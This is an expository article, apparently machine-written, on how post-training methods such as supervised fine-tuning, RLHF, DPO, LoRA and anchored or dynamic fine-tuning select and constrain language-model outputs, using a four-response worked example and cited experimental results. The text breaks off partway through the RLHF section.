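# How Post-Training Methods for Language Models Select and Constrain Outputs

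## What does it mean for training to select and constrain outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training is further training that turns the base model into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

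A base model can often produce the right answer before any post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of Meta's pretrained models, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, which is correct, and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on social services, John McCain and some facts about the calendar for 2009. The model was likely to produce the right answer but also a lot of text that no questioner wants, and post-training changes those likelihoods.

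Developers use several methods to select and constrain a model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead limits which weights can change, and developers can use it with any of these three objectives. Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each response, for example by comparing it with the known answer to a sum.

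Each post-training method has a selection criterion, which determines which sets of output probabilities count as better, and constraints, which make some sets unreachable or penalize them. Two methods can share a criterion and still produce different models because their constraints differ.

### From tokens to whole responses

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, x is the prompt, y is the response and T is the number of tokens in it:

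π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, the response has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The symbol π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token.

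Small changes in the probability of each token compound over a long response. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the whole response has a probability of about 0.018. Raising each token to 0.99 increases that to about 0.134, more than seven times as high. Early tokens also determine the context for later ones, so a change in the first few words can change the rest of the response.

Standard language models give every token a nonzero probability. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that such policies typically have full support, meaning that no response has a probability of exactly zero. Training therefore selects an output by making it more probable at the expense of others. It cannot set each probability separately, because the same weights produce the probabilities for every response to every prompt. An update that raises the probability of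 one response will usually change the probabilities of others, including some that nobody examined.

### One prompt, four responses

Real models choose among more responses than anyone could list. A toy case with four is enough to compare the methods, and the same four will serve throughout. Suppose that one prompt has the possible responses A, B, C and D, with these probabilities under the base model and these rewards:

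| Response | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 |

The base model's most common response earns no reward, and it produces the best response, D, only 5% of the time. B and C earn the same reward, so the rewards alone give no reason to keep or change the base model's 2-to-1 ratio of B to C. The base model's average reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.55, while a model that always answered D would average 2.

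*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that a model that gives only the top-scoring response is undesirable, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and D really were the best response. One reason is that a spread of probabilities lets people measure how uncertain the model is, and that information is lost when the model has a single answer. In practice, collapsed models also produce less fluent and more repetitive text. Training therefore has to keep the policy from collapsing onto the top-scoring response. Most methods do this by keeping the policy close to an earlier model, which requires a way to measure how close the two are.

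### KL divergence in both directions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

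Let P be the base model from the table, and let Q be a changed model that has moved nearly all of D's probability to C, with 0.50, 0.30, 0.199 and 0.001 on the four responses. A and B contribute nothing, because their probabilities are the same in both and log 1 is zero. With natural logarithms:

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.15 × log(0.15 / 0.199) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ −0.042 + 0.196 ≈ 0.153

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.199 × log(0.199 / 0.15) + 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.05) ≈ 0.056 − 0.004 ≈ 0.052

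The change to the model is the same in both lines, but the first figure is about three times the second because the average is weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The near-disappearance of response D therefore adds a lot to KL(P ‖ Q), where D has a weight of one in twenty, and very little to KL(Q ‖ P), where its weight is one in a thousand. If Q dropped D altogether, KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, while KL(Q ‖ P) would be only 0.058.

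In training, one of the two distributions is usually a target, and the other is the model moving towards it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the common names, "forward KL" when the target comes first and "reverse KL" when the model does. Graduate Descent's blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* calls these "inclusive" and "exclusive". A target-first divergence is large when the model misses something the target contains, and a model-first divergence is large when the model produces something the target almost never does. Usage varies, and some papers say "forward KL" for the divergence from the base model to the trained one, with no target involved, so it is safer to write out the order.

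### Projection onto what the model can reach

If a model could represent any distribution, the order would not matter much, because both divergences are zero only at the target. Real models can represent only some distributions, so the best that training can do is find the one among them with the smallest divergence. Mathematicians call this a projection. It resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line, except that the result depends on the order in which the divergence compares the two distributions.

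In this example, the target is unrelated to the rewards above and puts 0.48 on each of A and D and 0.02 on each of B and C. The model can represent only two distributions: a broad one with 0.25 on every response, and a narrow one with 0.94 on A and 0.02 on each of the others.

| Reachable distribution | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Narrow | 1.20 | 0.57 |

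With the target first, the broad distribution scores better because it covers both of the responses that matter, even though it wastes half its probability on B and C. With the model first, the narrow distribution scores better because nearly everything it produces is also common under the target, and its low probability on D adds little penalty.

Both orders occur in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution of the example responses, and Huang and colleagues show that training minimises a divergence with this target first. Dymetman shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to a projection with the model first. A projection can also start from the base model and find the closest distribution that meets some requirement, such as never producing a wrong answer. This distribution keeps as much of the base model as the requirement allows.

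### Fixed data and on-policy data

Training methods also differ in where they get the responses the model learns from. Zhao and colleagues call learning off-policy when the responses come from a source other than the current model, such as human experts, another model or an older version of the same model. Learning is on-policy when the current model generates the responses and something then scores them. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO normally use a dataset that developers fix in advance, while in RLHF the model generates new responses during training.

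The source of the responses affects which ones are available for training. Suppose an on-policy method samples eight responses to the example prompt at each step. At the start, the chance that none of them is D is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about two-thirds of early steps contain no instance of the best response to reinforce. If D had a base probability of one in ten thousand, the method would miss it in more than 99.9% of steps. A fixed dataset can include D, but it may not cover the mistakes that the model actually makes, which on-policy sampling constantly produces.

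The two approaches also differ in whether the training target moves. *TMS* (2026), a paper on combining them, stresses that in supervised fine-tuning the target stays fixed while the policy changes. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the responses come from a policy that changes with every update, and Huang and colleagues treat the target as moving with it.

### What holds the policy back

The most visible constraint is an explicit penalty. In RLHF, the objective usually subtracts β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy) from the reward. The reference policy is a fixed model, often the one the stage began with, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. The penalty is there partly to keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty as too conservative.

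This kind of penalty is hard to separate cleanly from the criterion, because together they determine the best available distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* uses this point to dispute the common idea that a model-first penalty must produce narrow models and a target-first penalty broad ones. The choice of penalty changes both the shape of the target and how the model approaches it, so the lesson from the broad and narrow distributions above does not directly apply.

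The source of the responses constrains training even when the objective contains no penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by training a language model of 3 billion parameters on science questions with four different objectives. Two were on-policy, meaning they used the model's own responses: GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that also makes wrong answers less likely, and a simpler variant that learns from correct answers only. The other two used outside responses: supervised fine-tuning, which learns from correct answers only, and SimPO, which contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods ended much closer to the base model in KL divergence. The simpler variant uses the same form of loss as supervised fine-tuning but applies it to the model's own correct answers. The experiment covers only one task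 and a small model, but it separates the source of the data from the use of negative examples, which most comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning do not.

Developers can also restrict the parameters that training may change, as low-rank adaptation does. This limits outputs only indirectly, since a small change to the weights can in principle alter many probabilities. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy for a simplified single-layer model. The bound depends on the adapter's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix. It is much less clear how tightly the bound would constrain a full-size model.

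The length of training and the size of each step also limit how far a model moves from its starting point. A short run with small steps keeps the model close, and in plain supervised fine-tuning little else does. Length also affects whether the limit on trainable parameters matters. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, low-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning at first and fell behind only after a number of steps that grew with their rank.

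More training steps can also narrow a model's outputs even when the reward doesn't favour any of them. Huang and colleagues analyse a procedure that samples responses from the current model and trains on all of them with the same reward. On average the parameters do not change. But random sampling makes each step noisy, and under a condition on the curvature of the entropy (a measure of how widely the probabilities spread), this noise alone lowers the expected entropy at every step. The same argument applies if every response gets a reward of −1, although one might expect that to spread the probabilities out.

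### The four methods side by side

The table describes the methods in these terms. The entries for the first three follow the standard formulations in *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a lecture by Archit Sharma. "Anchor" means whatever ties the trained model to an earlier one.

| Method | Data used | Criterion | Anchor | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example responses, fixed in advance | High probability for the example responses | None in the objective, only the starting weights | All weights |
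| RLHF | Human comparisons for the reward model, then fresh responses from the current policy | High score from the reward model | A KL penalty towards the reference policy | All weights |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses, usually fixed in advance | The preferred response gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference policy | The reference policy, inside the loss | All weights |
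| LoRA | Whatever the chosen objective needs | None of its own | The original weights, frozen, plus any anchor in the chosen objective | A small set of added weights |

The methods in the first three rows train all weights by default, and adding LoRA to any of them replaces that entry with the one in the last row. Thinking Machines used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning on instruction-following and reasoning data, and for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. DPO can also train an adapter, because its loss depends on the model only through the probabilities it gives to responses. Describing a model as "fine-tuned with LoRA" therefore leaves out which responses the training favoured.

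## What does supervised fine-tuning select?

Supervised fine-tuning looks for the weights that make all of the example responses together as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Multiplying thousands of small probabilities gives numbers too small to work with, so the loss uses logarithms. For N pairs of a prompt xᵢ and a response yᵢ, it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

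A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier tokens in the example. Each token therefore adds the negative log of its own probability to the loss.

Now take one prompt for which the dataset holds many responses, and let data(y) be the share of them that are y. The loss for that prompt splits into two parts:

−Σ data(y) log π(y) = −Σ data(y) log data(y) + KL(data ‖ π)

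The expected loss in supervised fine-tuning is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence KL(data ‖ model). Training cannot change the entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence, which is zero only when the model matches the data. The target distribution is therefore the data distribution, whatever probabilities the base model started with.

### Training on 70% B and 30% D

Suppose developers collect responses to the example prompt, and 70% of them are B and 30% are D. The base model's loss on this data is 1.74, of which 0.61 is entropy and 1.13 is KL divergence. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logits shows that each training step changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's share of the data minus its probability under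 the model. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1.

| Response | Base probability | Share of data | Logit update | After one step | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The optimum does not depend on the base model's probabilities. If the base model had given A 5% and D 50%, training would still end at 70% B and 30% D. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 1.30, but only because the developers happened to collect good responses. C earns the same reward as B, but its probability falls to zero because the developers collected no examples of it.

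The base model does affect the path that training takes. Its ratio of B to D is 6 to 1, and after one step the ratio is about 7 to 1, even further from the data's 7 to 3. Training can therefore move away from the data in some respects before it moves closer, and a run that stops early can keep much of the base model's distribution.

Most datasets contain one response per prompt, so a model that fit the data exactly would reproduce that response every time. A mixture like 70/30 arises across many similar prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them and cannot easily fit each one separately.

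### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the example responses. If a partly trained model has 10% of its probability left for A and C, the loss is the same whether A or C gets it, although A is worthless and C is as good as B. Training lowers the probability of both, and lowers A's logit faster only because the base model gave A more probability. Weighting some examples more than others does not add information about whether A or C is better. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it.

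The loss also treats incidental tokens like essential ones. A worked solution contains the steps that matter along with choices of wording, formatting habits and occasional mistakes. If the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to both the crucial digit in a calculation and the word "so" where it would usually write "therefore", the loss pushes both logits up with the same strength, 0.95. Li, He and colleagues argue that a low probability can mean either that the model has something to learn from the example or that it already had a good alternative.

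The loss also doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) split one model's long reasoning traces by whether the final answer was right and trained Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, separately on each set. After 16 passes over the data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the model trained on right answers scored 37.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 29.3% and 23.4% respectively. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, which could explain why training on them worked at least as well. Either way, most of what the model learned from these examples evidently didn't come from their final answers.

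### Learning rate and number of passes

Supervised fine-tuning has no reference policy in its loss, so the result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on the number of passes through the data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) varied these settings one at a time on four datasets from commercial customers. After about two passes, the loss on held-out examples began to rise, output quality on the customer's task stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not raise the useful number of passes much beyond two.

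Kopiczko and colleagues found nearly the opposite for long reasoning traces. With the number of updates fixed at 51,200, Olmo3-7B averaged 39% across three benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples. The held-out loss kept rising as the scores improved. Part of the explanation is probably that models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their responses within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished response has no answer to mark. More passes do not always help, since Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

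The evidence on learning rates is also mixed. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), larger rates could improve Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the new task but caused substantial losses in its earlier abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where the smaller of two rates caused the greater loss. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 64.2% on an instruction-following test before training, and after one pass it scored 54.3% with the larger rate and 40.5% with the smaller. A second pass at the smaller rate raised its mathematics scores considerably but left instruction-following at 41.6%, so too little training does not seem to fully explain the lower score.

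### Choosing the data chooses the target

Developers have more direct control through the data. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that if a source produces response y with probability q(y), and training gives it weight w(y), the target distribution is proportional to q(y) × w(y). Filtering is the case where each weight is 1 or 0.

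Suppose developers sample responses from the base model and discard those with zero reward. B, C and D remain in their old proportions, so the target is 60% B, 30% C and 10% D, with an average reward of 1.10. This target is the filtered model, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on such samples minimises the KL divergence with the filtered model as its first argument. If the developers instead weight each response by its reward, the target becomes 55% B, 27% C and 18% D. If they keep only responses with a reward of 2, the target is 100% D. The loss formula is the same in all three cases, and the reward affects training only through the choice of examples.

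*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that training a model on only its own valid outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. Human curation can work in a similar way. O'Neill and colleagues built their datasets by having a model draft each response, an evaluator grade it and explain its faults, and the model revise it until it passed. A model trained on these datasets learns to satisfy the evaluator without receiving any grades.

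Filtering can only select from the collected responses. If a particular response is missing from the samples, more passes over them will not produce it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related limitation. Removing negative examples prevents them from severely damaging the model, but it also keeps the policy close to whatever produced the data, so further progress requires fresh samples.

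### The gradient as a policy gradient

Even without a filter, it is possible to write supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning. A policy gradient method samples responses from the model and, for each one, moves the weights in the direction that makes the response more probable, multiplied by its reward. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes the demonstration y* more probable. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turn this into an average over the model's own responses by multiplying and dividing by π(y):

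∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × ( 1[y = y*] / π(y) ) × ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and 1[y = y*] is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which the reward is one divided by the demonstration's probability for the demonstration and zero for every other response. Wu and colleagues call this an implicit reward, but it differs from the implicit reward in DPO.

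For the data with 70% B and 30% D, the implied reward of each response is its share of the data divided by its probability under the model. That gives 2.33 for B, 6 for D, and 0 for A and C. As training proceeds, the values for B and D approach 1, which both reach at the optimum. An ordinary reward would stay fixed, so D's would remain higher than B's. The implied reward depends on the model and the data, so it describes how training changes the model and does not add a separate preference among responses.

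Wu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/π(y) harms generalisation because it becomes very large when the model assigns a demonstration a low probability. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "gradient explosion". The arithmetic does not support that description for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A response with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, but the model would sample it only one time in twenty, so the two factors cancel. Estimating the gradient by sampling would give very noisy results, but supervised fine-tuning uses the demonstration directly. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a demonstrated token's logit is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1.

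Gan and colleagues found that training became volatile when they removed their limit on the weights. But their method also trains on below-average responses with negative weights, so the experiment does not isolate what happens in supervised fine-tuning.

The equivalence has another limit. Li, He and colleagues note that even if we treat each next token as a sample from the model, the text before it still comes from the demonstration. The model therefore isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. A correct answer in different words also receives no reward.

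Supervised fine-tuning raises the logits of unlikely demonstrated tokens much more strongly than a policy gradient with a plain reward of 1 for matching the demonstrated token. If the model gives that token probability π, the average policy gradient would push its logit up by π × (1 − π), whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes it up by 1 − π. For a token with a probability of 0.01, these values are about 0.01 and 0.99.

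### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), Wu and colleagues' correction, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. Training treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so the push on the logit becomes π × (1 − π). Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that this is essentially the same as maximising the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. The table shows their direct comparison of the two objectives. Each mathematics score is an average over five benchmarks, and the medical score is an average over ten.

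| Task and model | Before training | Standard loss | DFT or its equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | Wu and colleagues |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
| Factual questions from Natural Questions | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 | Wu and colleagues |
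| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |

DFT helps most where the base model already assigns high probabilities to the training text. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the mathematics tokens an average probability of 0.81, while the models gave the puzzle tokens only about 0.01. At 0.01, DFT makes the training update about a hundred times weaker, and the model never learns the puzzles. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to prompts that the model currently fails. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.4% with this weighting and 52.2% without it. These weights apply to whole demonstrations, so a method could in principle favour difficult prompts while still discounting unlikely tokens within them.

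Two results suggest that DFT works for a different reason from the one that motivated it. The derivation concerns whole responses, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, the average score was 15.75, slightly below the untrained model's. Only weighting individual tokens helped. Li, Qiu and colleagues applied the standard loss only to tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this scored 32.04, against 32.75 for the DFT equivalent and 17.00 for the standard loss on all tokens. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from ignoring unlikely tokens, which are mostly noise on familiar mathematics.

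Gan and colleagues found smaller gains in their own comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DFT beat supervised fine-tuning on five of six mathematics benchmarks, by two to about five points.

### Why Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning adds a KL term

DFT also changes the target distribution. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round of training reached its optimum, a token's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times its share of the data. If we treat the four responses as single tokens, the first round gives 93% B and 7% D, and the second gives 97% B and 3% D. In the limit only B remains, and the average reward is 1.00, compared with 1.30 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data, because D was the better response but less common in the data. Real training steps stop short of each optimum, but *PriFT* (2026) shows the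 same tendency in a trained model, where tokens that start out likely rise quickly towards a probability of 1 and many unlikely ones stay near zero.

One remedy is to compute the weights once, from a frozen copy of the base model, which would hold the example at 93% B and 7% D. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) keeps the changing weights and adds a penalty for leaving the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use

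loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(base ‖ π)

with λ set to 0.05 in their main experiments. For the four responses, the optimum is about 95% B, 3.5% A, 1% C and 0.6% D. With the base model first, the penalty keeps every response possible, including the worthless A, but it does not restore D to its 30% share of the data.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 examples and tested it on medical questions. Its average score was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after ASFT. Adding the KL term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave only 31.0%, so the term helped only in combination with the token weights. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, ASFT scored 30.5% and DFT 26.0%, but with 30,000 examples DFT scored slightly higher. Computing the KL term requires the base model's probabilities, which more than doubled memory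 use, from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A low-rank version of ASFT needed only 41 gigabytes, because switching off the adapter recovers the base model, and it scored 39.5% on the medical questions.

In Gan and colleagues' comparison, ASFT beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but on only one with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so the benefit of ASFT seems to depend on the model.

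## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback select?

Supervised fine-tuning requires people to write good responses, while RLHF only requires them to recognise the better of two. Human judgement then affects the language model only through the reward model's score.

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. After 5,000 such choices, raters preferred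 the trained model's writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT, a general assistant. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

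### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To train it on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

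With the rewards from the running example, people would choose D over B 73% of the time, D over A 88% of the time, and B over C half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down by one minus that probability. If 73% of people choose D over B, the pushes balance when the two rewards differ by 1. If everyone chooses D, the pushes never balance, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

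Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained policy. The scale of the rewards does affect the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

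### The first policy-gradient step

The trained reward model scores responses sampled from the language model. The policy gradient weights each response by its advantage, which is its score minus the average score for that prompt, so below-average responses become less probable. When averages are computed exactly rather than estimated from samples, the update to a response's logit is its probability times its advantage. The table shows one step with a step size of 1, assuming the reward model has learned the rewards correctly.

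| Response | Probability | Advantage | Logit update | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.275 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.366 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.068 | 0.171 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

D has more than three times B's advantage but gets about half the push, because the model rarely produces it. The ratio of B to D rises from 6 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1. If the exact steps continue, the ratio keeps rising for four steps before it starts to fall. B stops gaining altogether once the average reward passes 1, which happens when D becomes more common than A. Without a penalty, training would eventually put almost all the probability on D, but a run that stops early mainly replaces A with B.

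### Clipping

Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and further updates can carry the policy a long way on the strength of a few samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, limits this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximise the average of

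min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. They suggest ε = 0.2. If we treat the four responses as single actions, a sample of D gives the policy a reason to raise D's probability from 0.05 to 0.06 and no further until the next batch. A sample of A gives it a reason to go from 0.50 down to 0.40. Taking the minimum keeps the correction at full strength when a change has gone the wrong way, for example if D has become less likely.

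Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability ratio outside the clipping range, but updates driven by other samples can still push it out. In language models, clipping usually applies to each token separately. If ten tokens each become 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about six times as likely.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. The last average is negative because the unrestricted version did much worse than a random policy on one task.

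### The KL penalty and the target distribution

The penalty towards the reference policy is a separate part of the objective. For one prompt, RLHF maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where ref is the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues used their supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, and here the base model will serve. In practice, developers subtract β × log(π(y)/ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled response. At the start of training the two policies are identical and the penalty has no gradient, so the first step is the one in the table above whatever the value of β.

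Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the probabilities spread out and to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their writing tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

To find the distribution that this objective aims at, define

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

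where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β log p(y) − β log ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the terms in ref cancel:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × ( r(y) − β log π(y) + β log ref(y) ) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals p. So the target distribution p is the only optimum.

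| | Reference | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| KL(target ‖ reference) | 0 | 0.20 | 2.25 |

A one-unit reward advantage multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. D starts one-sixth as likely as B and overtakes it only when β is below about 0.56. The base model's probabilities affect the target at every positive β, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, where the target doesn't depend on them. B and C have equal rewards, so their ratio stays 2 to 1 at all these values, though trained models often don't preserve such ratios.

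Training only approximates this target. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. The main InstructGPT models were also trained with a third term in the objective, which rewarded a high likelihood for pretraining text and moves the optimum away from p. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on some public benchmarks.

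### When the model cannot represent the target

The same identity applies to models that can represent only some distributions. Since β log Z is constant, the policy with the highest objective in any restricted set is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ p). This proves Dymetman's result that training with the penalty is a reverse KL projection, where the model is the first argument of the divergence.

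Suppose the model can only stay as it is or answer D practically every time. Always answering D earns a reward of 2 and diverges from the reference by log(1/0.05), or about 3.00.

| | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always D | −1.00 | 1.25 |
| Target (out of reach) | 0.74 | 1.29 |

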